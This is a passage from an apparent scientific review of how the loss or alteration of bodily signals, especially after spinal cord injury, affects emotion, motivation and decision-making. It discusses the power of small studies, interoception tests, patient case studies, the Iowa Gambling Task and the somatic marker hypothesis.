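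The missing heart response in Nicotra's study also holds up fairly well. The patients reported no active nerve pain and didn't meet the criteria for a mood disorder. Their hearts did slow at the shock, which a drug that blocked the vagus nerve would have prevented. A mild head injury could still explain the missing response. So could chance, because there were only seven patients and no one seems to have repeated the experiment with a larger group. Pistoia's finding about naming fear and anger is less secure, because low mood, recent trauma and the fixed list of answers could each produce it.

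### What a small study can detect

The main weakness in the evidence for normal ratings is the small size of the groups. Statisticians often call a difference of half a standard deviation a medium effect. If arousal ratings average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, meaning that most people's ratings fall between 3 and 7, a medium effect would lower the patients' average to 4. Many people would notice such a change in their emotional life.

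A study's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. The table gives the power of a simple comparison of two groups at the usual 5 percent significance level, for the group sizes in these studies.

| People in each group | Study with groups of this size | Power for a medium difference (0.5 SD) | Power for a large difference (0.8 SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Nicotra and colleagues | 14% | 28% |
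| 15 | Galli and colleagues | 26% | 56% |
| 19 | Prieto Sánchez and colleagues | 32% | 67% |
| 20 | Guadagni and colleagues | 34% | 69% |
| 26 | Sritharan and colleagues | 42% | 81% |
| 64 | None of these | 80% | 99% |

With 19 people in each group, a study would find no significant difference 95 percent of the time if the injury had no effect on emotional feeling, and 68 percent of the time if it caused a medium loss. A nonsignificant result is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely if the injury has no effect as if it causes a medium loss, so it is weak evidence against such a loss.

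If spinal cord injury greatly reduced how aroused people feel, the chance that Prieto Sánchez's team and Guadagni's team would both miss the effect is about 10 percent. If the reduction were medium, the chance is about 45 percent. Together, the picture studies therefore make a large loss of felt arousal unlikely, but a medium one is still quite possible.

Mixing high and low injuries lowers the power further. If high injuries greatly reduce felt arousal and low injuries don't affect it, the average effect in a group of 19 split about evenly between them is half as large, and the study has only about a 22 percent chance of detecting it. Pecchinenda and colleagues recommend comparing people with complete, long-standing injuries at or above T6 with people injured lower down. This would separate high from low injuries and also match the two groups on much of the experience of paralysis.

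Small groups also distort positive findings. With seven people in each group, a difference has to exceed about 1.2 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so any significant difference will look very large even if the true difference is modest. Nicotra's team had to search the whole brain and used a stricter test, which makes the exaggeration worse. The regions they identified are more useful for deciding where to look next than for estimating how much an injury changes the brain.

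Few spinal centres can recruit 64 suitable patients for one experiment. Comparing each person with themselves, as Scandola's team did with the hand and the foot, requires far fewer. If a person's two scores correlate at 0.7, about 21 people are enough to detect a medium difference with 80 percent power. This design suits reactions to a particular part of the body. It is harder to apply to fear in general, because the brain has no sympathetic control of the heart after a complete neck injury, so researchers cannot test the same person with and without it.

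## What interoception contributes to feeling

A spinal cord injury removes many bodily signals at once and also causes paralysis and often pain. Other conditions and experiments change fewer things at once. Pure autonomic failure weakens bodily arousal without causing paralysis, and some brain injuries destroy the tissue that receives signals from the body. Researchers can also speed up an animal's heart, or ask a volunteer to pose a smile, and see whether feeling changes.

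In these cases, the signal from the body can be absent, weak or false. It is absent if the nerves that carry it or the brain tissue that receives it is lost. It is weak if the nerves work but the body barely responds. It is false if the body becomes aroused, or seems to, when nothing emotional has happened. According to theories of interoceptive inference, fear can survive when the signal is absent, should lessen when it is weak and can arise when it is false.

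### Measuring how well people sense their bodies

If bodily signals shape feelings, people who sense their bodies better should feel differently from people who sense them poorly. Psychologists use three measures to test this. Accuracy is how closely a person's judgement matches what the body is doing. Self-reported sensitivity is how well people believe they sense their bodies. Insight is how reliably people are more confident when their judgements are right than when they are wrong. Sarah Garfinkel and colleagues showed in *Knowing your own heart* (2015) that a person can score high on one of these measures and low on another.

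Most studies of accuracy use the heart, and the most popular test is the heartbeat-counting task, which the German psychologist Rainer Schandry introduced in 1981. Jones, Komes and colleagues (2025), in *Interoception in migraine is characterised by normal accuracy but altered sensibility*, used a typical version. Participants sat in a dim, quiet room and silently counted their heartbeats, without taking their pulse, between a spoken "Start" and "Stop". They did this 20 times, for periods of 17 to 47 seconds, and after each one rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Electrodes recorded the true number of beats. The score for each period was:

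accuracy = 1 − |actual beats − reported beats| ÷ average of the two

The study compared 58 women who had frequent migraines, occasional migraines or none. The groups didn't differ in accuracy or in insight, which was the correlation between a person's accuracy and confidence over the 20 periods. They did differ in confidence, but no pair of groups differed reliably once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

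A person can do well on the task without feeling a single heartbeat. For example, if someone's heart beats 70 times a minute, it beats about 55 times in 47 seconds.

| What the person does | Beats reported | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Feels 40 beats and reports only those | 40 | 0.68 |
| Feels nothing and assumes one beat a second | 47 | 0.84 |
| Feels nothing and assumes 70 beats a minute | 55 | 1.00 |

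*Heartbeat perception is causally linked to frontal delta oscillations*, a 2025 study, cites pooled results in which people who did well at counting their heartbeats also did well at counting things they could see. Defenders of the heartbeat-counting task point out that people's scores are fairly stable over time, with correlations between about 0.41 and 0.81. The 2023 critique *Interoception* replies that the scores may be stable because people's beliefs about their heart rate are stable, and that the large meta-analyses find no relationship between the scores and the measures that theories say they should predict.

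In the main alternative, people hear a series of tones and judge whether these coincide with their heartbeats. Guessing one's heart rate doesn't help, but the task is very hard. *Operationalizing the Mind–Body Connection* (2026) reports that only about one person in three reaches the threshold for detecting their heartbeat, and that most people who do well on this test don't do well at counting heartbeats. People also feel the beat at different moments after the heart contracts, so someone who feels it late may call a delayed tone simultaneous. *Individual Differences in Heartbeat‐Tone Synchronicity Judgments* (2026) concludes from such differences that the common two-choice version is a poor test too.

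Researchers are still looking for a replacement. Ferentzi, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *Cardiac Interoceptive Accuracy*, compared counting, tone-matching and a newer hybrid in 73 young adults to find out how the three were related. *The Electrocardiogram‐Based Phase Adjustment Task (PAT‐ECG)*, published in September 2026, describes a test in which people shift the tones themselves until they seem to match their heartbeats. Another 2026 study, *Validity and Reliability of the Heart Rate Matching Task*, tested how well people could estimate their heart rate. Scores correlated with heartbeat counting under the original instructions, but not when people were told to count only the beats they felt, as one would expect if the original counting task mostly measures estimation.

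These problems weaken Montoya and Schandry's finding that people with high spinal cord injuries sense their hearts less well and also feel less emotion. An injury can change a person's resting heart rate, so patients who estimated their heartbeats from their old rate would score badly even if their sensation was intact. Many reported links between interoceptive accuracy and emotion in healthy people have the same weakness. Cases in which researchers know what has happened to the bodily signal are better evidence.

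### Absent signals

In 1971 Ian Waterman, a 19-year-old butcher in Jersey, fell ill with what seemed to be a stomach infection. His immune system apparently attacked the large sensory fibres below his neck, and he permanently lost his sense of touch there and his sense of where his limbs were. His muscles still worked, but at first he couldn't control them. Over several years he taught himself to walk by watching his body and planning each movement. If the lights went out, he fell over. The neurophysiologist Jonathan Cole told his story in *Pride and a Daily Marathon* (1991).

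One reply to Cannon is that posture and muscle tension distinguish fear from rage. If people needed feedback from their muscles to tell the two apart, Waterman should have had trouble distinguishing his emotions after he lost it. Cole instead describes a man who despaired early on and later took fierce pride in staying out of a wheelchair. Because this evidence is biographical, it can't exclude a modest emotional loss, but it does make it hard to believe that muscle feedback is essential.

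Waterman still feels pain, temperature and the workings of his organs, so his case does not test whether emotion can occur without feedback from the body. The thin fibres that survive in his condition are the ones most likely to matter for feeling, and they also carry some pleasant touch. In 2002 Håkan Olausson and his colleagues slowly stroked the arm of a woman with similar nerve damage. She felt a faint, pleasant pressure, and a brain scan showed activity in her insula but not in the usual touch areas.

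Damage to the insula removes the body's signal at the brain end of the pathway. Scans link the insula closely to sensing the body. *Psychophysiology of neural, cognitive and affective integration* (Critchley, 2009) describes an experiment by Critchley's group in which people judged whether tones were in time with their heartbeats. Activity and the amount of grey matter in the right front part of the insula predicted how well each person did, and both also correlated with the person's day-to-day anxiety. These correlations can't establish that the region is necessary, though, and evidence from patients who have lost it suggests that it isn't.

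Sahib Khalsa and colleagues published one such case in 2009. A brain infection had destroyed nearly all of the insula on both sides of the brain, along with much of the anterior cingulate cortex, in a man they called Roger. They infused him with an adrenaline-like drug that speeds up the heart, while he turned a dial to show how strongly he felt it beating. His ratings rose and fell much as healthy men's did. When they numbed the skin of the chest where the heartbeat felt clearest, the healthy men could still track their hearts, but Roger couldn't. Khalsa and colleagues concluded that people can feel the heartbeat by two routes, one through the insula and the cingulate and the other through the skin.

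That result is relevant to spinal injuries because a complete neck injury removes the skin route but leaves the vagus nerve and the insula intact. Most patients have therefore lost only one of the two routes.

In 2013, Antonio Damasio, Hanna Damasio and Daniel Tranel described a patient known as B., in whom the same kind of infection had destroyed the insula on both sides. He still reported pain, pleasure, hunger, joy and sadness, and acted accordingly. This is a serious problem for a theory that feelings depend on the cortex's map of the body. The Damasios and Tranel responded by placing the basic map in the brainstem, where B.'s nuclei that receive signals from the vagus nerve and the spinal cord were intact. They gave the insula a later role in connecting feelings with thought. This revision is anatomically plausible, but it also means that B.'s case no longer counts against the theory.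 B. also had severe amnesia, so nobody could ask him to compare his feelings with those he had before the illness. His case therefore shows that he still had feelings, but not whether they were as strong as before.

Damage in and around these areas can make feelings worse. Poerio and colleagues' overview describes a study of 20 patients with damage to the frontal or temporal lobes, the insula or the basal ganglia (movement centres deep in the brain). When they tried to breathe in time with a visual cue, the patients reported more anxiety than healthy people did, especially when the rhythm was fast or irregular, and controlled their breathing less well. The damage varied too much to attribute the anxiety to the insula, and failing at a task is itself upsetting. Still, people whose brains receive or process bodily signals poorly do not necessarily feel less.

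### Weak signals

In people with pure autonomic failure, the nerves from the organs to the brain mostly still work, and they accurately signal that the body has reacted little, even to something frightening. The condition therefore isolates the loss of bodily arousal better than a spinal cord injury in the neck, which also disrupts signals from the body to the brain.

Hugo Critchley's group scanned such patients in London for *Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states* (2001), using tasks that normally raise blood pressure, including mental arithmetic and squeezing a hand grip. The researchers were testing the idea that the brain represents the body first in the pons, which regulates it automatically, and again in the cingulate and medial parietal cortex, which track how its state changes with circumstances. Activity in the pons differed between patients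 and controls whatever the task, whereas the differences in the two cortical areas depended on the task. The paper reports only "subtle impairments" in emotion, which later accounts have sometimes exaggerated into a great loss of intensity.

*Fear Conditioning in Humans* (Critchley, Mathias and Dolan, 2002), a follow-up study, examined where in the brain arousal makes a difference. Eight patients and nine healthy people saw two angry faces, one of which came with a loud noise on 30 percent of trials. Sometimes a neutral face followed so quickly that participants didn't consciously see the angry one. Participants pressed a button to say whether they liked each face, and faster responses to the face paired with the noise indicated that they had learned the link.

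When the dangerous face was hidden, the right amygdala responded to it equally in patients and controls. When people consciously saw the face, the patients' response was weaker in the amygdala on both sides, the right insula and part of the orbitofrontal cortex. One area of the right insula responded more only when people were both aware of the face and able to become aroused. The pattern suggests that the brain can register a threat without the body's help, and that the body contributes to the conscious reaction. But the scans come from only the four patients and six controls who had learned the link. Because these people were selected for having learned it, the scans can't show whether autonomic failure impairs learning. Participants also weren't asked how afraid they felt.

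*Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004) gave patients a wider set of tests. They recognised emotions in faces and reasoned about other people's thoughts as well as healthy people did. They scored lower only on a test of emotional attribution, which may depend more on what a person feels, and the problem wasn't limited to any one emotion. This result needs further validation, according to the paper. *Autonomic contributions to empathy* (Chauhan, Mathias and Critchley, 2008) reported a questionnaire study in which 15 patients with autonomic failure described themselves as less moved by other people's emotions than younger or older controls did. Age, sex and mood didn't explain the difference. Guadagni's patients with spinal injuries, most of whom should also have had reduced arousal, felt as much for others as their controls did.

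Pure autonomic failure may also affect the brain. *Cardiac noradrenergic deficiency revealed by 18F-dopamine positron emission tomography* notes that post-mortem examinations have found Lewy bodies, the protein clumps typical of Parkinson's disease, in the brainstem of virtually all patients. According to *Quality of life and disability in pure autonomic failure* (2025), between 24 and 34 percent of patients develop a brain disease within 4 to 10 years. A patient's slight emotional problem could therefore be an early sign of brain disease, unrelated to reduced bodily arousal. This makes the condition poor evidence that arousal contributes to feeling, but better evidence that feeling survives without it, since patients kept most of their emotional abilities despite reduced arousal and possible brain disease.

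Parkinson's disease itself shows a similar split between bodily response and judgment. In *Facial feedback and autonomic responsiveness reflect impaired emotional processing in Parkinson’s Disease*, patients' skin responded less than healthy people's to unpleasant and highly arousing pictures, but the patients could still tell pleasant pictures from unpleasant ones and exciting ones from dull ones. However, sorting pictures correctly is easier than being moved by them, and some earlier studies found that patients' ratings were blunted too.

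Beta-blockers weaken the signal for a few hours in a healthy person, allowing a comparison that injuries don't. Reisenzein and Stephan's summary that these drugs seldom change healthy people's emotions is based mostly on calm or mildly emotional situations. In a stressful situation, the drug has more arousal to block. In 2021 Jennifer MacCormack and colleagues gave 90 healthy young adults either propranolol or a placebo before they had to give a speech and do arithmetic in front of judges. The people whose bodily response the drug had clearly blunted reported less of the tense, unpleasant feeling that the task produces. This is weaker evidence than a difference between the whole groups would be, because people who respond strongly to a drug may differ in other ways.

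Propranolol also enters the brain, so it might calm people directly. And a violinist who takes a beta-blocker before a concert stops trembling and plays better, and so has less to be afraid of. The drug could therefore relieve stage fright even if fear isn't a feeling in the chest.

### False signals

Absent and weak signals have given small or uncertain effects. The results are more dramatic when researchers create an alarm in the body.

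In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues tested three women, two of them twins, whose amygdala had wasted away on both sides because of Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The third woman, aged 44, had not described feeling fear since childhood, according to The Scientist's *Scaring Those Who Have No Fear*. The women inhaled air rich in carbon dioxide, which is harmless in this dose but can make people feel that they are suffocating. All three panicked, compared with 3 of 12 healthy volunteers. Nature's *Researchers scare 'fearless' patients* (2013) noted that this contradicted a long-standing assumption that people can't feel fear without the amygdala, often called the brain's fear centre.

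The amygdala seems to be needed to recognise external dangers such as snakes. Carbon dioxide makes the blood more acidic, and sensors in the brainstem and the neck arteries detect this directly. This bodily signal therefore produced fear without needing the amygdala. Signals from both sets of sensors reach the brain without passing through the spinal cord, so carbon dioxide should also be able to frighten someone with a complete spinal cord injury in the neck.

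Breathlessness differs from other false signals because a person who can't get air is in danger whatever is happening around them. A fast heartbeat is more ambiguous. In 2023, a Stanford group that included Brian Hsueh and Karl Deisseroth tested the effect of a faster one in mice. They used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into the heart muscle and fitted each mouse with a vest that flashed light through the chest. The flashes raised the heart rate from about 660 beats a minute to 900 in short bursts, without surgery, drugs or any change in the surroundings.

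Mice whose hearts were paced to beat faster spent less time in the exposed parts of a maze and in the middle of an open box, which researchers take as signs of anxiety. The pacing also made thirsty mice press a lever for water less often when a press sometimes brought a shock, but not when there was no shock. It increased caution only when there was some risk, and it didn't seem unpleasant in itself, because the mice didn't avoid the place where they received it. The back of the insula became more active during the pacing, and when the researchers silenced it with light, the anxious behaviour eased.

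The mouse experiment is the clearest evidence that a signal from the heart can cause an emotional change, because the experimenters chose when the heart sped up. But a mouse that stays in a corner can't report what it feels, a limitation Cannon also admitted in his work with cats. Human results point the same way, but less clearly. People with postural tachycardia syndrome have hearts that race when they stand up. *Emotional orienting during interoceptive threat in orthostatic intolerance* starts from the hypothesis that such arousal can cause anxiety because the brain has not predicted it. But standing up also makes these patients dizzy, and the fear of fainting is reason enough to be anxious.

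False beliefs about the body can also affect feeling. In 1966 the psychologist Stuart Valins showed male students pictures of semi-nude women while they listened to what they believed were their own heartbeats. The sounds were recordings that sped up or slowed down for half of the pictures, and the students rated the women in those pictures as more attractive. Critchley's review concludes that people who wrongly think they are aroused may behave more emotionally, and that this involves the same brain areas as real arousal. This helps explain why some people with spinal injuries might keep the bodily part of their emotions, since believing that one's heart is pounding may have some of the same effects as a pounding heart.

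Inflammation is a slower example. Critchley describes studies in which healthy volunteers received a typhoid vaccine, which sets off a mild immune response. Activity changed in the substantia nigra, a midbrain area involved in movement and motivation. The change correlated with the blood level of interleukin-6, an immune messenger, and with slower reactions, which resemble the sluggishness of flu. Bladder and skin infections are common after spinal cord injury and can presumably affect mood through the blood, however damaged the cord is.

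Psychologists who manipulate bodily feedback have most often manipulated feedback from the face. The claim that people feel happier with a pen between their teeth comes from a 1988 experiment in which volunteers holding it that way rated cartoons 0.82 points funnier on a ten-point scale than volunteers holding it in their lips. In 2016, 17 laboratories repeated the experiment and found a difference of 0.03 points. In 2019, Nicholas Coles and two colleagues combined 138 studies of facial feedback and found an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who poses an expression has about a 56 percent chance of feeling the matching emotion more than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, compared with 50 percent if posing had no effect. A study needs about 390 people in each group to detect an effect that small reliably.

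Coles then brought believers and sceptics together to design a test they all considered fair. Their 2022 study tested 3,878 people in 19 countries. Some copied the smiles of actors in photographs, some moved particular facial muscles on instruction, and some held a pen in their teeth. Copying a smile and moving the muscles both made people happier, by roughly a third to half a point on a seven-point scale. This happened whether or not they were looking at cheerful pictures, so a posed smile could start a little happiness as well as strengthen it. The result for the pen was inconclusive.

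The pen is the only one of the three methods that hides the purpose of the experiment. People who copy a smile know that they are smiling and may feel or report what seems appropriate. But a pen smile is odd and stiff, so the weak result may mean only that it imitates a real smile poorly. Either way, Laird and Lacasse's best-known evidence for James is much weaker than it seemed in 2014, leaving a small effect on mild happiness.

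### Bodily signals in daily life

Laboratory experiments create sudden, strong bodily signals, but most feelings arise on ordinary days when the heart is doing nothing unusual. For *Interoceptive attention and mood in daily life*, Poerio, Klabunde and colleagues (2024) texted 107 volunteers ten times a day for five or seven days. Each message asked how they were feeling and whether they were attending to sounds or to any of 21 bodily signals, such as heartbeat, hunger or pain. The volunteers sent back 4,041 reports.

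Participants attended to sounds 83 percent of the time and to bodily signals about 20 percent of the time. When they attended more to their bodies, they felt worse and more tired. Attention to sounds showed a different pattern, so the result doesn't just reflect how much people notice in general. People who described themselves as good at sensing their bodies were no more likely to attend to them, which also suggests that accuracy and attention are separate.

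The direction of cause is unclear. A headache worsens a person's mood and draws attention to the head, but someone who is already miserable may also notice aches more. Bodily signals that people don't notice might still affect mood. The study does show that people can have feelings through most of the day without focusing mainly on their bodies. People with a spinal cord injury may therefore lose less of their everyday feelings than of the feeling of fright.

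### Starting a feeling and sustaining one

A false bodily signal can cause a feeling, even though losing real bodily signals rarely seems to take feelings away. The carbon dioxide experiment shows that one bodily signal can be enough to cause fear. It doesn't show that fear needs such a signal, since people can also be frightened by something they see, remember or work out.

Interoceptive inference can accommodate the difference, but only if the brain doesn't rely heavily on bodily signals when the body is quiet. In the earlier example of the breaking window, a bodily signal of rest, weighted three times as heavily as the prediction, cut fear from 8 to 3.5. People with pure autonomic failure get roughly this signal whenever something frightens them, but they lose far less fear. For fear to settle at 7, which might count as a subtle loss, the signal would have to have one-fifth the weight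 of the prediction.

The brains of patients with autonomic failure may have learned over years of illness to discount signals from a heart that never responds, or people may never have relied much on those signals. Beta-blockers offer one way to test this, because a healthy brain has no time to adjust to a first dose. If the brain normally relies heavily on signals from the heart, a first dose should reduce fear far more than years of autonomic failure do. The evidence so far suggests a small reduction at most, and only in people under real stress, which favours the view that people never relied much on these signals.

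The signals also differ in how much emotion they can produce on their own. Air hunger can cause terror in a safe room. A racing heart made mice more careful in risky places but had little effect elsewhere. Similarly, Marañón's injections left most people trembling but calm. A posed smile adds a little cheerfulness. It seems that the body can produce an emotion by itself when the signal indicates an urgent need, and that otherwise it mainly strengthens an emotion the situation has already prompted.

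Losing bodily signals can probably take away feelings about the body, such as hunger, breathlessness and pain, but not feelings about other things, such as fear of losing a job or grief for a friend. A person who receives no signal about an injured foot, through nerves or blood, has no reason to feel pain in it. None of the patients described here lost fear or grief of this kind when they lost bodily signals.

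The identity claim, that an emotion is nothing but perceived bodily change, fits these results badly. Waterman, B. and the people with autonomic failure each lost a large part of what James thought emotion was made of, yet kept most of their emotional life. A follower of James can answer that each lost a different part. Waterman still had feedback from his organs, the people with autonomic failure still had feedback from their muscles and skin, and B. had a whole body and an intact brainstem. The necessity claim, that feeling needs at least some feedback, survives for the same reason. But its defenders now have to say that almost any remaining feedback is enough, so the claim explains little about why feelings are strong or weak.

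The evidence gives more support to a modest form of the intensity claim. Bodily arousal seems to amplify some feelings, mostly fear and anxiety, and its loss seems to reduce them by less than Hohmann's interviews suggested. These cases barely test the developmental claim, because all the patients had a responsive body at least throughout childhood. Waterman was 19 when he fell ill, and pure autonomic failure begins in middle age. *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* suggests that its patients may be protected by responses they had established earlier, perhaps with the help of as-if representations in the brain.

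## Motivation, decision and desire with reduced bodily arousal

People whose bodies respond less to danger may feel somewhat less fear. They could still want the same things, choose as sensibly as before and care about the same people, because emotion and motivation have several parts that can change separately.

A feeling is what a state, such as pleasure or dread, is like for the person in it. A drive is a push from a bodily need or urge, such as hunger, thirst or lust. Wanting means being drawn towards a particular thing, and deciding means choosing one of several options. Valuing something means caring about it in a way the person would endorse on reflection.

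A hypothetical 40-year-old man has a complete spinal cord injury at T4. Sex feels different because he has no sensation below his chest, and he no longer has the urge that used to build up over a few days. But he still wants to be in bed with his wife because he likes being close to her. He chooses an evening and empties his bladder first, since a full one could trigger autonomic dysreflexia. He goes to this trouble because he values his marriage as much as he did before the injury. A questionnaire about his sex drive would show a severe loss, even though he might be having sex almost as often as before.

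His reasons are common among people with spinal cord injuries. Kim Anderson and her colleagues published an internet survey of 286 of them in 2007, and the main reason they gave for seeking sex was intimacy.

### Somatic markers

Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis extends his theory of feelings to decisions. It proposes that when a person considers an option, the brain calls up the kind of bodily state that followed similar choices in the past. An unpleasant state discourages the choice and a pleasant one encourages it. These markers quickly eliminate most of the bad options, so the person has only a few to think through. They can be conscious gut feelings or affect a choice without the person noticing. They can also come from the as-if loop.

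The idea grew out of work with a patient, E.V.R., who lost much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets, because of a brain tumour. His intelligence and memory were intact, and he gave normal answers to hypothetical ethical dilemmas. But he chose unsuitable friends and business partners and didn't learn from the results. Damasio's group found that patients with this damage reacted abnormally to emotional material, both in their bodies and in the feelings they reported. The group thought this caused the patients' bad decisions.

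If the somatic marker hypothesis is right, people who have lost bodily signals should make poor decisions, though how poor depends on the version of the hypothesis. Colombetti (2008), in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, separates a general version, in which bodily states are needed to make any decision, from a specific one, in which they help people anticipate long-term results. Under the general version, somebody with little bodily feedback should have trouble even choosing lunch, whereas under the specific version they could manage that but might make poor investments.

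### The Iowa Gambling Task

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, introduced a card game meant to reproduce E.V.R.'s problem in the laboratory. The player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and picks cards one at a time from four decks, trying to make as much as possible. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know the schedule of penalties or that the game ends after 100 cards.

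| Deck | Winnings from ten cards | Penalties in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $1,000 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $500 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $500 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay twice as much per card as decks C and D, but after penalties the player loses an average of $25 a card. Decks C and D earn the player an average of $25 a card. Someone who picked at random would break even on average.

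The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B for a while and then moved to C and D. E.V.R. and six patients with similar damage kept going back to A and B. Like the healthy players, they avoided a deck after a heavy loss, but they returned to it sooner. E.V.R. played no better when the researchers retested him, the last time more than six months later.

In 1996 the Iowa group also measured skin conductance during the game. After some experience of it, healthy players began to sweat slightly before they chose a card, and more before choosing from deck A or B, but the patients with prefrontal damage did not develop this response. The group took the sweating as an outward sign of the somatic marker.

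### Players with reduced bodily feedback

North and O'Carroll (2001), in *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, expected people with complete injuries at C6 to play a card game for money more riskily than matched healthy people. The two groups of 20 didn't differ significantly in the cards they chose or the money they ended with. North and O'Carroll suggested that the vagus nerve, other nerves outside the cord and hormones may matter at least as much as signals through the spinal cord.

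As with the picture studies, groups of this size could easily miss a medium difference. But the statistics that Bechara and colleagues reported for the prefrontal patients imply a gap of more than three standard deviations from healthy players, and a study of North and O'Carroll's size would detect a gap a third as large about 95 percent of the time. The original gap was probably exaggerated, because the Iowa group had picked patients who were already making bad decisions in daily life. Still, a neck injury clearly doesn't leave people with decision problems like E.V.R.'s, though it might make them slightly worse at the game.

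Results from patients with pure autonomic failure are similar. *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* reports that they were unimpaired on the gambling task. In their critical review, *The somatic marker hypothesis*, Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) add that the six patients played significantly better than the controls, so the small sample can't explain why no deficit appeared. This is true as far as it goes, but about a fifth of healthy adults choose more often from the bad decks, and a few such players in a control group could make patients with ordinary scores look good by comparison.

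The hypothesis is hard to defend here by appealing to the as-if loop. In 2003 Critchley's group found less grey matter than normal in the anterior cingulate and insula of 15 people with autonomic failure. These regions help represent the body, so Dunn and colleagues argue that both of Damasio's loops should have been impaired. The researchers who tested the patients replied that feedback from the muscles and skin was still intact.

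Only two findings favour the hypothesis, and both are weak. In one study, twenty people with peripheral neuropathy, which reduces signals from the body, played slightly worse than controls. This result had appeared only as a conference abstract when Dunn and colleagues wrote. In the other study, people with epilepsy played the game with and without covert electrical stimulation of the vagus nerve. They improved during the game with stimulation and got worse without it, but their overall results didn't differ.

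Dunn and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis, like Damasio's account of feeling, is almost impossible to disprove by studying patients. However, people with complete spinal cord injuries in the neck and people with autonomic failure routinely make decisions, which counts against the strongest form of the general version.

### Whether the game needs gut feelings

The hypothesis depends heavily on a 1997 claim that players start choosing from the good decks before they know which decks are good. The Iowa group had interrupted the game and asked players to say all they knew and felt about it. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that such open questions missed much of what people knew. After the first 20 cards, and then after every ten, they asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the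 deck they would keep if they could have only one.

Most of the students could already identify a good deck in the first round of questions. They reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it, and almost everyone who chose well could give a reason that would justify it. Maia and McClelland also noted that the order of the cards makes A and B the best decks early in the game, so players who start with them are responding sensibly to what they have seen.

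In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied that a marker needn't be unconscious and that knowledge isn't enough to make people choose well. Some of their prefrontal patients worked out which decks were bad and kept choosing them. The group argued that something must connect what a person knows to what they do, and proposed that emotion does this. The point about the patients is fair, but in making this reply the group gave up much of what had made the 1997 result striking, and they didn't establish that the connection runs through the body.

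Maia and McClelland hadn't measured sweating, so it could still have come before players knew which decks were good. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, repeated their experiment with 32 people, mostly postgraduates, who played for real money while electrodes on their fingers measured sweating. Most knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards. Before that, sweating in the seconds before a choice didn't differ between good and bad decks. Sweating after a penalty did, but only in players who later showed knowledge of the decks. So a bodily reaction to losing money might help people learn, or might just be stronger in people who are paying attention.

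It isn't clear what the sweating before a choice means, either. In 2002 a group led by Tomb rearranged the payoffs so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players still learned to prefer the good decks, but they sweated more before choosing from them. This fits a response to high stakes better than a warning about bad options, although Damasio's group answered that markers can also signal good prospects. In 2004 a group led by Crone tested 96 students, and only the best-performing third reacted differently to good and bad decks before choosing. The middle third learned the game without this difference.

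These criticisms also weaken the evidence from patients. If people can win by remembering which decks lost them money, normal play after a neck injury can't show that gut feelings are unnecessary in decisions where people can't track their wins and losses, such as whom to trust. Normal play does show that people with much less bodily arousal can learn from losses and give up a quick reward for a better result later. The game measures only how people decide, since the experimenter sets the goal of winning money.

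### Sexual desire

All but one of Hohmann's 25 men reported less sexual excitement after their injuries. Excitement includes the response of the genitals, the feeling of being aroused and the urge to have sex, and after a cord injury one can occur without another. In 1995 Marca Sipski and her colleagues showed erotic films to women with complete injuries at T6 or above. The films made the women feel aroused but, unlike in uninjured women, didn't increase blood flow to the vagina. Touching the clitoris did increase it, although the injury had removed normal feeling there.

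Surveys often find that sexual desire falls after spinal cord injury, but the fall can have many causes. Kreuter and colleagues reported in 2011 that about 80 percent of the women with spinal cord injuries in their Nordic survey had had sex since the injury. The women who avoided it mentioned physical problems, low desire, low self-esteem and feeling unattractive. Some antidepressants reduce desire and delay orgasm. Long-term opioid painkillers can lower testosterone, which is often already low in men with spinal cord injuries, and low testosterone can reduce desire through a hormonal route that doesn't depend on the nerves in the spinal cord.

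People who no longer feel much sexual desire can also remain interested in sex and wish they felt more desire. In 2004 Anderson asked 681 people with spinal cord injuries which lost function they would most like to recover. Those with neck injuries most often chose arm and hand use, while those with lower injuries most often chose sexual function, ahead of walking.

### Hunger and thirst

Cannon's theory of hunger resembled the theory of emotion he later attacked. In 1912 his student A. L. Washburn swallowed a balloon that recorded the contractions of his stomach, and signalled whenever he felt a hunger pang. The pangs came with the contractions, so Cannon concluded that the contractions caused hunger. But in 1931 Wangensteen and Carlson described a man who still got hungry after surgeons had removed his whole stomach.

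Hunger also depends on nutrients and hormones in the blood, and thirst depends largely on the blood's saltiness. These signals, and those in the vagus nerve, survive a cord injury at any level, so both drives should largely remain. Even so, lost sensations of hunger and thirst were among the few items on which Lenggenhager's patients differed from controls, and Pecchinenda and colleagues cite work in which people with spinal cord injuries had difficulty recognising their basic physical needs. A person might not notice their stomach rumbling or tightening and still eat eagerly when food arrives, which would be a change in feeling more than in drive.

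What people eat and drink after spinal cord injury is a poor guide to their hunger or thirst. Paralysed muscles use less energy, so a smaller appetite may accurately reflect a smaller need for food. People who empty their bladders by catheter at set times often limit what they drink, and can be thirsty but choose not to drink. People who can't lift a cup also have to ask for every drink. A useful test would have people with high and low injuries rate their hunger after the same number of hours without food, then let them eat freely with whatever help they need. The literature on emotion after injury includes no such test.

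### Fatigue, apathy and reward

Apathy is a lasting loss of motivation, with or without sadness. James would have expected it in a person with no bodily feeling, and Sollier's patient, who neither loved nor disliked anybody, seemed to have it. Yet in Moro and colleagues' review of 59 studies, the tables of what each study measured have columns for attention, memory, anxiety and depression but none for apathy. Depression scales are a poor substitute because many count tiredness, bad sleep and loss of appetite, which an injury or its treatment can cause in someone who isn't depressed.

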